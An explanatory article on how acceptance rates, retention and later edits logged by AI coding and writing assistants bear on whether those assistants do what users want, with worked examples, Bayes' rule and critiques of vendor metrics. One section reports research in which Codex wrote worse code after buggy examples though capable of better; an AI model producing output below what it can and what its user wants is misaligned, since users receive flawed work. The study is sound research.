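# Suggestion acceptance, retention and later edits as evidence that AI assistants do what users want

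## What assistants record and what intent alignment means

AI coding and writing assistants propose text that a user can accept, change or ignore. A code editor might suggest the rest of a line as a programmer types, and an email program might suggest the end of a sentence. A developer can also ask a chat assistant for a function, or give a whole task to a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands over many steps). These products automatically record much of what the user does next. Such records are usually called telemetry.

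Companies rely on these records. GitHub's *The road to better completions* lists acceptance rates and retained text among the measures GitHub uses to decide whether to release a new model for its assistant, Copilot. Vendors also give customers dashboards, with advice on how to read them. JetBrains, which makes programming editors, calls its acceptance charts "indicators of quality and relevance" in *Enhanced AI Management and Analytics for Organizations* (2026). GitHub tells managers that acceptance rate helps show whether suggestions are "relevant and trusted". Both companies treat accepting a suggestion as a sign that the assistant produced what the user wanted. How far this is justified depends on what the products log and on what it means for an assistant to do what its user wants.

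### One suggestion, from opportunity to merge

The best-documented records come from inline completion, the grey suggested text in a code editor. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) describes the events that Copilot logged at the time. Suppose a developer is writing a check that lets adults into a website. They type the comment "only users over 18" and start a new line.

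The first event is an opportunity, which occurs when a rule of thumb in the editor and its plugin indicates that a completion might be appropriate, for instance because the cursor is not in the middle of a word. The plugin then sends the surrounding code to a model on a server. More rules drop the request if the developer has already typed on, and determine how much of the model's response to display. A rule or model that determines whether a suggestion appears is called a display filter. Most opportunities end with no suggestion shown because of this filtering.

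Suppose the plugin suggests the line `if user.age > 18:` and logs it as shown. When the developer presses Tab, the plugin logs the suggestion as accepted. The log records the keypress but not the reason for it. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a developer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80% of suggestions by accident, which probably doesn't make the developer more productive.

Copilot then checked the accepted text again after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. The reasoning was that a wrong completion wastes the developer's time in review, and wastes more when the developer goes back to delete it. Ziegler and colleagues used four intervals because, they concede, nobody knows the right time to check. Suppose that after four minutes the developer changes `>` to `>=` so that eighteen-year-olds count as adults. The suggestion counts as unchanged at 30 and 120 seconds, but only as "mostly unchanged"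 at 300 and 600 seconds.

Next the developer commits the work, which saves it to the project's history. To link committed lines back to suggestions, the Cursor editor stores a signature of every line its AI suggests and compares these with the lines in the same author's later commits, according to Cursor's *Usage Analytics*. If an automatic formatter rewrites a line, the signatures may no longer match, and Cursor then counts the line as "Other", along with everything the developer typed by hand.

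The last stage is the pull request, a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers review and may merge. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics* include daily pull request activity for a company or a single repository, and Cursor counts the pull requests from its cloud agents that maintainers merge. One merged pull request can hold hundreds of lines from several contributors, so the count can't be traced back to the `if` statement. To follow that line further, researchers have to search the project's history to see how long it stays unmodified, a measure called code survival.

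### Chat, agents and prose

Chat assistants have no equivalent of pressing Tab to accept a suggestion, so vendors have to decide which actions count as acceptance. GitHub counts clicks on "apply to file", "insert at cursor", "insert into terminal" and the Copy button, but not Ctrl+C. If two developers copy the same ten lines from the chat panel into the same file, one with the Copy button and the other with Ctrl+C, GitHub records an acceptance only for the first.

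The notion of acceptance barely applies to agents. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* explains that Copilot's agent has no "suggest then accept" step because it edits files directly, and the sample record there shows 2,342 lines added, 947 deleted and zero acceptances. In JetBrains' *AI activity and impact*, by contrast, every line that the company's agent Junie or OpenAI's Codex adds or removes counts as accepted from the start, and the count drops only if the user presses one of several rollback buttons. The count doesn't change if a developer deletes the agent's code by hand or never looks at it. The same behaviour by an agent and its user can therefore be recorded as no acceptances in one product and 100% acceptance in the other.

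Some agents do ask before they edit. The sample data in Cursor's *Analytics API* list 145 suggested changes, of which 98 were accepted and 47 rejected. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring* documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, logs whether each edit was accepted or rejected and where that decision came from. If the source is "config", the software decided without prompting anyone, for example because the user had earlier granted permission for the whole session. A count of "accept" entries can therefore include automatic approvals as well as human decisions, unless it is filtered by source.

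A writing suggestion in an email or document editor goes through the same early stages as a code completion. The user pauses in typing, grey text appears, and the user presses a key to accept it and perhaps edits it later. The last step is sending or publishing the text instead of committing code. No compiler or test suite can expose a bad sentence, so a later edit is often the only sign in the log that something was wrong with it.

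### The measures, worked through

Most published figures are ratios between these events, and two of them can be calculated from counts alone. Acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. Acceptances per opportunity is the number accepted divided by the number of times the plugin checked whether to make a suggestion.

The other measures compare the accepted text with the text in its place later. The standard tool is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Exact retention is the share of accepted suggestions with an edit distance of zero after a stated time. Near-exact retention allows some edits. Ziegler and colleagues require a distance below 33%, reasoning that a long completion that needs a few repairs may still have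 helped. Retained characters are the number of accepted characters, rather than suggestions, that are still there. GitHub adopted a measure of this kind after concluding that focusing heavily on acceptance rate could favour short, simple suggestions.

In an invented one-hour log, the plugin registers 40 opportunities and shows 10 suggestions, of which the developer accepts four. Five minutes after each acceptance, the plugin measures the edit distance between the accepted text and the current text, then divides it by the length of the accepted text.

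| Accepted text | Text five minutes later | Edit distance | Distance ÷ length | Characters retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return total / count` | `return total / count` | 0 | 0% | 20 of 20 |
| `if user.age > 18:` | `if user.age >= 18:` | 1 | 5.9% | 17 of 17 |
| `for item in items:` | `for user in users:` | 6 | 33.3% | 12 of 18 |
| `print(result)` | (deleted) | 13 | 100% | 0 of 13 |

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
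|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
| Acceptances per opportunity | 4 ÷ 40 | 10% |
| Exact retention at five minutes | 1 ÷ 4 | 25% |
| Near-exact retention at five minutes | 2 ÷ 4 | 50% |
| Retained characters at five minutes | 49 ÷ 68 | 72% |

The same hour of work gives a retention figure of 25%, 50% or 72%, depending on the definition. The two middle rows of the log show that edit distance, which measures how much was typed, is a poor guide to how wrong a suggestion was. Changing `>` to `>=` fixes a real error in who gets into the website, but the suggestion counts as nearly unchanged because the edit adds only one character. Renaming `item` to `user` doesn't change what the loop does, but the suggestion narrowly misses the 33% limit and counts as lost.

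Acceptance rate has a different weakness, which is that the vendor controls the denominator. Suppose a stricter display filter had held back five of the six suggestions that the developer ignored. The rate would jump from 40% to 80%, with the same four acceptances and the same model. Acceptances per opportunity would stay at 10%. (For scale, Copilot users in the 2022 study accepted 27% of the completions they saw.)

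Vendors also differ in what they count. GitHub's acceptance rate for completions counts suggestions, whereas JetBrains divides accepted lines by generated lines and treats part of a line as one accepted line. A developer who takes one ten-line suggestion and ignores nine one-line suggestions has an acceptance rate of 10% by the first method and 53% by the second.

### Two definitions of intent alignment

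The standard definition of alignment is based on what the assistant is trying to do, which none of these measures captures. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that an AI system A is aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this property "intent alignment", for example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

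The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. A's behaviour is aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted and was only mistaken about what that was. Knowing more about H would make A a better assistant but not a more aligned one. An aligned assistant would also consider whether to ask H first, based on how much the choice matters and how annoying the question would be.

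The logs therefore don't directly measure intent alignment as defined here. Users accept or reject outputs, and an output can directly show at most intent match, meaning agreement with what the user wanted, whatever the cause. An aligned assistant that buys apples when H wants oranges fails on intent match, while an assistant that doesn't care what H wants may buy oranges by luck or because most people like them. The clarifying question also does badly on this measure, because it contains nothing for the user to accept.

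Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system. Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) ran into that problem with Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of Copilot. Given how OpenAI trained it, they thought it more natural to describe Codex as trying to continue the text in front of it than as trying to help. If so, it should follow buggy code with more buggy code, however well it can program. To test this they replaced motives with conditions that an experimenter can check. A model is misaligned with its user's intent if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and

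- the model is capable of outputting A instead, and
- the model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

"Capable" here includes latent abilities that an experimenter can bring out by improving the prompt, training the model further on far less data than it was originally trained on, or altering its internals. It also includes any ability the model must be using to succeed at another task. The conditions are sufficient for misalignment, but the paper does not present them as necessary, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned.

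The two definitions agree about an honest mistake if the buyer of apples had no way to tell that H preferred oranges. They can differ on a model that fails to recognize what the user wants but would have done so after a little extra training. Chen and colleagues would call that model misaligned, while under Christiano's definition it might have made an honest mistake.

Their experiment applied these conditions to Codex. They gave it programming problems preceded by three solved examples, whose solutions were either correct or subtly buggy. In some runs they added an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code was faulty. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples, the gap grew with model size, and the instruction helped only a little. The better results after clean examples showed that the model could have produced A, the better code. For the other condition, they assumed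 that a little training would easily teach the model to detect the instruction. They also considered whether the model did worse simply because the buggy prompts were unlike its training data, but thought this unlikely to matter much because the public code it was trained on is full of such bugs.

### What telemetry can test

Telemetry bears on one part of the Codex definition, the user's preference between A and B. It records the user's reaction to B, but in most cases the user never saw A. An acceptance therefore shows that the user chose B over continuing without it, which is weaker evidence than a preference for B over the best line the model could have written. A rejection shows that the user passed over B but doesn't identify A. Edits are more informative because they supply a candidate for A. For example, a developer who changes `>` to `>=` has written down the preferred line.

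The log contains no direct evidence about the two capability conditions. That one edit has at least three possible explanations. The model may have been too weak to get boundary cases right. It may have been capable enough, but nothing in the file indicated that eighteen-year-olds should be admitted. Or a note at the top of the file may have stated the rule, and the model copied an off-by-one error from the function above even though it could have followed the note. The model is misaligned by the Codex definition only in the last case, but the log would show the same thing in all three, a suggestion that was shown, accepted and changed by one character. Telling them apart requires running the model again with other prompts, as Chen and colleagues did.

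It is even harder to tell what the model was trying to do. Chen and colleagues doubted that inputs and outputs alone could always show whether a model is aligned, and called for tools that examine its internals. Product telemetry usually contains less than the full inputs and outputs. By default, the data that Claude Code exports for a company's own monitoring include each prompt's length but not its text, according to Anthropic.

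### Three things a user can want

Both definitions depend on what the user wants, a phrase Christiano thought "even more problematic" than "trying". An assistant can aim its output at the literal request, what the user wanted at that moment, or what the user would endorse on reflection.

In the age check example, "only users over 18" literally means `> 18`, which is what the assistant suggested. At that moment the developer wanted to admit adults, which takes `>= 18`. Suppose the project already has a shared function that looks up the age of majority in each user's country. On reflection, the developer would rather call that function, and would say so at once if a colleague pointed it out. Otherwise, the line corrected to `>= 18` may stay in the project for years, and every measure would count it as retained even though the developer would, on reflection, choose something else.

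The recorded events give more evidence about some of these targets than others. For inline completions there is often no literal request to compare with, only half a line of code. Acceptance and edits in the next few minutes mostly reflect what the user wanted at that moment. Review, merging and code survival leave time for reflection, but by then other people and other causes also affect the result. If someone rewrites the age check after six months, the developer may have reconsidered it or the law may have changed, and the project's history can show the same edit in either case.

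## Why acceptance is indirect evidence of what a user wanted

Acceptance is a noisy signal of whether a suggestion matched what the user wanted. A developer who presses Tab may have read the suggestion and found exactly what they wanted, or may have glanced at it and decided to check it later. If they keep typing instead, the suggestion may have been wrong, or they may never have looked at it. The strength of this evidence depends on how often users accept suggestions that match what they wanted, how often they accept ones that don't, and how common matches are among all suggestions.

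### An example with Bayes' rule

Suppose an assistant shows 1,000 suggestions, of which 300 match what the user wanted. Careful and careless users both accept 70% of the matches, but careful users accept 10% of the mismatches, while careless users accept 30%.

| | Careful users | Careless users |
|---|---|---|
| Matches accepted | 210 of 300 | 210 of 300 |
| Mismatches accepted | 70 of 700 | 210 of 700 |
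| Acceptance rate | 28% | 42% |
| Share of accepted suggestions that match | 75% | 50% |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. For careful users the calculation is

(0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.21 ÷ 0.28 = 75%.

An acceptance raises the chance of a match from 30% to 75% for careful users and to 50% for careless ones. But the careless users, who accept more suggestions, end up with more unwanted code. A company that sees only the two acceptance rates could easily conclude that the careless users had a better model, and a better model could have produced their 42% rate. If 53% of suggestions matched, careful users would also accept 42% of them, but 89% of the accepted ones would match, compared with 50% for the careless users at the same acceptance rate.

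Telling these cases apart requires separately measuring how often users accept suggestions that don't match what they wanted. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) measured this by counting how often participants accepted incorrect suggestions included as attention checks, but ordinary product logs contain no comparable checks.

Real users seem to differ in how readily they accept suggestions. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Two of the best predictors of acceptance were the share of suggestions the developer had accepted in the past and the version of the editor. The first could partly reflect the work people do, because some developers write the kind of code that models predict well. The link with editor version is harder to explain. The company confirmed that newer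 versions generally came with newer models, but accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions, so acceptance there did not simply rise as the models were replaced.

### When a suggestion saves time

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion*, start from the programmer's time instead of the match. Their model has these quantities, all of them averages for a given suggestion in a given situation:

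- V, the time to verify the suggestion, meaning to read it and decide
- E, the time to edit it after accepting it
- W, the time to write the code by hand
- L, the time spent waiting for the suggestion to appear
- p, the probability that the programmer accepts it

If the editor shows the suggestion, the programmer always pays V, then pays E with probability p and W with probability 1 − p. If the editor shows nothing, the programmer pays W. The utility of showing the suggestion is the difference between the two, minus any waiting:

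utility = W − [V + p × E + (1 − p) × W] − L = p × (W − E) − (V + L)

Showing the suggestion saves time only if this is positive, which happens when p is above a threshold that Mozannar and colleagues call P*:

P* = (V + L) ÷ (W − E)

Suppose a block of code takes 20 seconds to write, 3 seconds to verify and 5 seconds to edit, with no waiting. P*, the chance of acceptance at which a suggestion neither saves nor wastes time on average, is then 3 ÷ (20 − 5), or 20%. A suggestion with a 50% chance of acceptance saves 4.5 seconds on average, and one with a 10% chance wastes 1.5 seconds. For a short line that takes 4 seconds to write, 3 seconds to verify and no time to edit, P* is 75%. Two suggestions with the same chance of acceptance can therefore have very different values.

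The threshold depends on the assumption that writing the code after a rejection (W) takes longer than repairing it after an acceptance (E). If repairs took longer than starting from scratch, the programmer would lose time even on suggestions they were certain to accept. The simplified formula above also uses the same W whether or not a suggestion is shown, so it leaves out any help a programmer gets from reading a suggestion they then reject.

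The main difficulty is measurement. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict verification time from the code and the suggestion, measuring it as the gap between the moment a suggestion appeared and the next logged event. Their best model explained 13% of the variation (R² = 0.13), and they thought editing and writing times would be even harder to predict. They could estimate p, the probability of acceptance, from logged acceptances and rejections, although their predictions improved a great deal when they also knew what the programmer was doing at the time. Without good estimates of the times, they had to compare p with a fixed threshold, even though the true threshold, P*, varies from one suggestion to the next.

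### A filter that hides likely rejections

The display filter they built on this idea works in two stages. When the programmer pauses, one model estimates the chance of acceptance from the code and the recent session, before Copilot has generated anything. If that estimate is clear enough, the filter decides immediately, which avoids generating a suggestion that nobody will see. If it isn't, Copilot generates the suggestion and a second model decides, using the suggestion as well, including its length and Copilot's confidence in it. The designers can adjust how readily the filter hides suggestions, for example by requiring that programmers would have rejected at least 95% of those it hides.

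The data came from 535 programmers at Microsoft who wrote Python with Copilot over two weeks. They saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted 33,523, or 19.9%, although the paper gives the acceptance rate as 21.4%. The second-stage model predicted the response correctly 81% of the time for programmers it had not been trained on, but always predicting rejection would be correct about 80% of the time. A better measure is how often the model ranked an accepted suggestion above a rejected one, which was 78% of the time.

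The test was retrospective. Mozannar and colleagues took suggestions that programmers had already accepted or rejected and worked out which ones the filter would have hidden. At one setting, which ignored the cost of generating suggestions, it would have hidden 52.9% of them, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. The acceptance rate before filtering was 22.5%. The paper calculates the new rate as

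22.5% × (1 − 0.529 × 0.087) ÷ 0.471 = 45.6%.

Here 0.087 is the share of hidden suggestions that programmers had accepted, and 0.471 is the share of suggestions still shown. The bracket contains an error. Multiplying 0.529 by 0.087 gives 4.6%, which is a share of all suggestions, but the formula treats it as a share of the accepted ones. Subtracting it from the original acceptance rate gives

(22.5% − 52.9% × 0.087) ÷ 47.1% = 38.0%.

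Programmers accepted 225 of every 1,000 suggestions. The filter hides 529, including 46 of the accepted ones, which leaves 179 acceptances among the 471 suggestions shown. The same error affects a milder setting that hides 25.3% of suggestions, where the paper reports a rise of 7.2 points but the corrected figure is 5.8. Mozannar and colleagues expected their 45.6% to be an overestimate, though they don't mention this reason.

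Even with the correction, the acceptance rate rises by more than two-thirds although the same model is writing the code, and the programmers lose about a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted. Whether they are better off depends on the verification time, which Mozannar and colleagues could barely predict. With the invented figures from before (3 seconds to verify, and 15 seconds saved by each acceptance), hiding 529 suggestions saves 1,587 seconds of reading and loses 690 seconds of help, a clear gain. If programmers dismiss a suggestion in one second, the filter saves only 529 seconds and leaves them worse off.

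### Filters in live use

A retrospective test can't show how people respond once a filter starts hiding suggestions, but several companies have put filters into their products. GitHub (2023) added a small model to Copilot that considers, among other things, whether the user accepted the last suggestion, and reported 4.5% fewer unwanted suggestions. JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025) describes a filter that raised acceptance by about 50% in randomized tests without any retraining of the model that writes the code. The share of code that came from completions stayed steady.

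Later tests at the same company suggest that acceptance can rise while completions contribute less of the code. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of filters for Java, Python and Kotlin in which acceptance rates rose by 33% to 48%, while the share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%. None of those falls was statistically significant, but each test had fewer than 300 users and could easily have missed a real fall. A larger test, with about 3,500 Kotlin users, used a model that controls whether a completion is requested at all. Acceptance rose by 2.7% and the share of completed code fell by 2.4%, both statistically significant. The model blocked around 20% of requests, but the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues attribute the gap to users changing how they worked,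 which created more opportunities for completions.

Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, tested a filter that blocks some suggestion requests using only behaviour, such as typing speed and recent acceptances, and not the code. After they switched it on, acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. But the second figure leaves out the 768 requests that the filter blocked. With those included, developers accepted 486 suggestions out of 2,190 requests, or 22.2%, so most of the improvement comes from the smaller denominator. The remaining rise, from 18.4% to 22.2%, can't be a direct effect of the filter, because blocking requests doesn't add acceptances. The study compared two periods and had only nine regular users, who may have become used to the tool or moved on to different work.

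Companies can avoid this confusion by publishing both the acceptance rate and how often suggestions appear. GitHub did so in *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions*, which covers a feature that proposes changes to existing code. The table shows how both measures changed in three 2025 releases, each compared with the version it replaced. Multiplying the two published changes gives the last column, the change in accepted suggestions for the same number of opportunities.

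| Release | How often suggestions appeared | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

April had the smallest rise in acceptance rate but by far the largest rise in accepted suggestions. The later releases could still be improvements, since developers had complained about too many suggestions, and in May they got the same number of useful ones with a fifth fewer interruptions. But ranking the three releases by acceptance rate alone would give the wrong order for the amount of accepted help.

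A filter also limits what a company can learn, because the log contains no reactions to the suggestions the filter hides. De Moor and colleagues have to switch the existing one off to collect unbiased training data for a new filter.

### What a rejection can mean

Whether developers accept a suggestion depends on when and how it appears, as well as on whether it is right. At the company that Jiang and colleagues studied, one developer gave slowness as a reason for rejecting suggestions, and several said they rejected them when they appeared too often. Acceptance also rose at Google after two changes that were not meant to make the model write better code. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, which reused recent model responses so that suggestions arrived sooner and changed less from one keystroke to the next.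 Acceptance rose by 17%. The second changed how Google's editor displays proposed edits, highlighting only the lines that really differ. Developers reviewed the edits 7% faster and accepted 2.2% more.

Many rejected suggestions go unread. Copilot logs a rejection when a programmer keeps typing. Google counts a rejection only if the suggestion was visible for at least 750 milliseconds. Suppose developers accept 30 suggestions out of 100, read and reject another 30, and type past the remaining 40 within half a second. The acceptance rate is 30% if every suggestion counts and 50% under Google's rule. JetBrains separately counts explicit cancellations, such as pressing Escape or moving the cursor, because these are more likely to indicate annoyance. Al Awad and colleagues record a rejection after 30 seconds of inactivity, so they can count a good suggestion as rejected because the developer took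 a phone call.

A rejected suggestion can also help. In the age check example, a suggestion that looks up the age of majority might remind the developer to call the project's shared function instead. The log would record a rejection, even though the suggestion led to better code. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out this kind of benefit. A filter trained on these logs would learn to hide such suggestions.

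### Why rates from different products don't compare

It is risky to compare the acceptance rates of two products. As an extreme example, Matt wrote in *Why You Should Not Trust All the Numbers You See*, an article for the coding assistant company Codeium, that Codeium could reach nearly 100% acceptance by hiding every suggestion except the semicolons at the ends of lines in Java.

Acceptance rates also depend on where an assistant offers suggestions. According to Codeium, about a third of the opportunities to make a suggestion arise in the middle of a line, where users accept less often. Suppose two assistants each show 200 suggestions at the ends of lines, and users accept 80 of them. One assistant also shows 100 suggestions in the middle of lines, and users accept 25. Its acceptance rate is 35%, against 40% for the other, even though its users get the same help plus 25 more useful suggestions.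 Codeium had a commercial reason to make this argument, since it claimed at the time to be the only company that offered mid-line suggestions, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Acceptance rates also differ between features within one company. At Google, developers accepted 45% of automatic completions and 68% of the edits they had requested in words. Someone who asks for an edit has stated what they want and is waiting for the result, so the higher rate doesn't show that the edits were better. JetBrains' *IDE Services 2025.6 Help* describes an overall acceptance rate that pools all the AI features a company tracks. A pooled rate can rise when developers start using a feature with a higher acceptance rate, even if no feature has improved.

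Comparisons within one product are safer, provided that other things stay the same. Matt defended acceptance rate for this purpose, as long as developers of the tool also watch the speed and number of suggestions. Codeium's preferred measure goes further and puts these factors into one number. Nick, in *The Golden Metrics*, defines characters per opportunity as the product of

- the share of opportunities in which the assistant tries to make a suggestion
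- the share of those attempts that reach the user
- the acceptance rate
- the average number of characters in an accepted suggestion.

When Codeium tested a model that was 60% larger, the acceptance rate rose by several percentage points. But the larger model was slower, and many of its suggestions arrived too late, so characters per opportunity fell. Codeium had to speed the model up before the change was worth making.

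Nick argued that nobody can game this measure, because a company can't raise it much without improving the product. It does deal with the denominator problem, since hiding a suggestion that users would have accepted now lowers the score. But it still counts every acceptance as a success, so the careless users in the first example would score twice as high as they would if only matches counted. By design, it also leaves out later edits, so a 200-character block that someone accepts and deletes a minute later still adds 200 characters to the total.

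## Usage logs from code completion tools

An acceptance is easier to interpret alongside other evidence, such as users' opinions of the assistant or what they later do to the text. GitHub collected both kinds of evidence in 2022, and the two were only weakly related. Later studies of other tools have tracked accepted code more closely.

### GitHub's survey of Copilot users

In February 2022 GitHub emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were testing Copilot free of charge. Ziegler and colleagues matched 2,047 responses to usage logs, mostly from the preceding four weeks. In that time the average respondent spent 77 hours in an editor with Copilot active, saw 1,872 completions and accepted 504.

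In the survey, users rated 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their average rating served as a score for perceived productivity. The score therefore measures how productive users felt with Copilot in general. They did not rate whether particular suggestions were what they wanted.

Of all the measures in the logs, acceptance rate correlated most highly with this score, but the correlation was only 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.058, so differences in acceptance rate account for about 6% of the differences in perceived productivity. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that this leaves much unexplained. Later researchers have been less careful. De Moor and colleagues, for example, cite the study as showing that acceptance rate "strongly correlates with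 perceived productivity".

The retention figures for accepted completions and their correlations with perceived productivity are below. The percentages are averages of individual users' rates, and "mostly unchanged" means within the 33% limit on edit distance.

| Time after acceptance | Unchanged | Correlation | Mostly unchanged | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 0.06 | 86% | 0.07 |
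| 120 seconds | 56% | 0.04 | 80% | 0.05 |
| 300 seconds | 51% | 0.02 | 77% | 0.04 |
| 600 seconds | 46% | 0.00 | 76% | 0.04 |

Users changed more than a third of accepted completions within 30 seconds. After ten minutes, 46% were untouched, 30% had light edits, and the remaining 24% were more heavily edited or deleted. Users who kept most of what they accepted felt hardly more productive than those who kept little. These figures come from a study of one product with an early model, so they are weak evidence of how well current assistants perform. The study is still useful because it measured acceptance, retention and opinion for the same people.

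### Why retention hardly mattered

Ziegler and colleagues did not expect this result. They explained it by saying that a suggestion can be "a useful template to tinker with", which may help more than a correct but obvious line that only saves a few keystrokes. A developer who accepts a ten-line function and rewrites half of it may gain more than one who accepts `return total` and leaves it unchanged, though only the second acceptance counts as retained.

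Their tables allow a partial test. If lightly edited suggestions are useful templates, a measure that counts them as successes should match users' opinions better than one that doesn't. The share of shown completions that were mostly unchanged after ten minutes did correlate more strongly with perceived productivity (0.22) than the share that were exactly unchanged (0.17). But counting more of the edited completions also makes the measure more similar to acceptance rate, which would raise the correlation regardless of why acceptance rate correlates with perceived productivity. The data on length give the template explanation less support. A template should usually be fairly long, because a short line leaves little to edit, but the average length of a user's accepted completions had a correlation of just 0.03 with perceived productivity.

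Perhaps retention did badly because it doesn't reflect how much help people got. Suppose one developer sees 100 suggestions, accepts 40 and keeps 20, while another accepts ten and keeps nine. The first has a retention rate of 50% and the second 90%, although the first kept more than twice as many useful suggestions. The 0.17 above corrects for this by dividing by suggestions shown instead of suggestions accepted. It is still below acceptance rate's 0.24, so subtracting the completions that users later changed made the measure a worse guide to their opinions. When Ziegler and colleagues added the 30-second retention figures to a model that already contained acceptance rate, the predictions did not improve significantly.

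Another possibility is that after a few minutes the accepted code is just part of the program, and people edit it for reasons unrelated to Copilot. Ziegler and colleagues expected this to happen at some point. It could explain why the correlation fell from 0.06 to 0.00, but not why it was so low after only 30 seconds.

Experience doesn't fully explain the link between acceptance and opinion either. Junior developers accepted more suggestions and reported larger gains, which could have produced a correlation by itself. But *Measuring GitHub Copilot’s Impact on Productivity*, the 2024 journal version of the study, reports a correlation at each of six levels of experience, from 0.14 among people with no professional experience to 0.27 among those with six to ten years.

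A general liking for Copilot is harder to rule out. Someone enthusiastic about the tool may press Tab more often and also rate it more highly, even if its suggestions are no better for them than for anyone else. The survey results fit this explanation quite well, because answers about satisfaction, speed and code quality were highly correlated, and the usage measures were related to all of them in much the same way. Retention would then predict the ratings poorly because edits depend on the code, not the user's attitude. To separate this from the template explanation, researchers would have to ask developers about individual suggestions soon after they had edited them.

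### Deletions and edits in Ansible Lightspeed

Red Hat and IBM published a more detailed account of what happens after users accept a suggestion. Their service, Ansible Lightspeed, writes code for Ansible, a language for automating computer setup. The user describes a task in a line of plain English, and the service suggests code for it, about six lines on average. In *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024) analysed 13 months of logs and compared each accepted suggestion with later versions of the user's file.

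Users accepted 40,938 of 62,099 suggestions, or 65.92%. The edits divide these as follows. (A module is the part of an Ansible task that determines which action to run.)

| What happened after acceptance | Suggestions | Share of accepted | Share of all suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 24,811 | 60.60% | 40.0% |
| Less than half edited, same module | 5,672 | 13.85% | 9.1% |
| Less than half edited, different module | 306 | 0.75% | 0.5% |
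| Half or more edited | 2,713 | 6.62% | 4.4% |
| Deleted | 7,436 | 18.16% | 12.0% |

The acceptance rate falls from 65.9% to 53.9% (33,502 ÷ 62,099) when deleted suggestions no longer count as accepted. Sahoo and colleagues propose a "strong acceptance rate", which also excludes suggestions that the user edited by half or more and those where the user changed the module. This rate is 49.08%, so a quarter of the accepted suggestions fail a fairly lenient test of whether the user wanted them.

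Sahoo and colleagues give at least two explanations for the deletions. Six lines of grey text are hard to read in an editor, so some users may have accepted suggestions in order to read them properly. In that case, pressing Tab was part of reviewing the suggestion and didn't express approval. Other users may have been trying different descriptions of the task to see what the service could do, then deleting the results. A suggestion deleted for this reason could have matched its description perfectly.

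Users sometimes edit the module even when Lightspeed chose the right action, although such an edit seems like a clearer sign of a mismatch because the rest of the task depends on the module. Sahoo and colleagues looked at 1,710 accepted suggestions where users had changed the module. In 346 of them, the user only shortened its name, for example from `ansible.builtin.debug` to `debug`, although Ansible's guidelines recommend the longer form. In at least 336 others, the user switched to a module that does much the same job. The rule about modules makes little difference to the overall result, since the strong acceptance rate would rise only to 49.6% if all 306 lightly edited suggestions with a different module counted as successes.

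A more serious problem is that the figures exclude most of the people who tried Lightspeed. Of the 10,696 who tried it and agreed to share their data, 6,786 never used it on a second day. Sahoo and colleagues left them out to avoid counting people who were only trying toy examples. But if some of them stopped because the suggestions were poor, the acceptance rate among those who stayed overstates how well the tool served everyone who tried it.

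Sahoo and colleagues also compare their 65.9% acceptance rate with much lower rates for Copilot and for Google's and Meta's internal tools, and attribute the difference to Lightspeed's specialized model. But part of the difference probably comes from how people use the tools. Lightspeed users have described a task and are waiting for the code, and Google's developers accepted far more of the edits they had requested than of the completions that appeared automatically.

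### More recent records of edits

The most detailed public record of edits to completions comes from a VS Code extension that saved a copy of the user's file whenever they paused for a second. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) used these copies to follow 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers. Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion entirely. In 2022, 24% of Copilot's accepted completions were gone or heavily changed after ten minutes, and the corresponding figure for Lightspeed was 25%. The three studies use different cutoffs and periods, so the similarity may be partly luck, but none of them supports treating an acceptance as final.

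This dataset has a selection problem too. Liang and colleagues started with 4,110 developers who had accepted completions, and kept only the completions whose later versions they could identify in the saved files. One check dropped later versions that no longer resembled the original. The 31% therefore covers only completions whose edits could be traced, and the rate for all accepted completions could be higher or lower.

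Liang and colleagues found that developers tended to keep nearly all of a completion or remove all of it. If developers often used completions as templates, many would be expected to survive in part. Lightspeed users, too, were almost three times as likely to delete a suggestion as to rewrite half or more of it. Template use probably explains some edits, but substantial rewriting seems to be less common than either keeping the code or deleting it. Some developers tried to adapt a completion before deleting it. After a small adjustment such as a new variable name, the next edit removed the completion 23% of the time.

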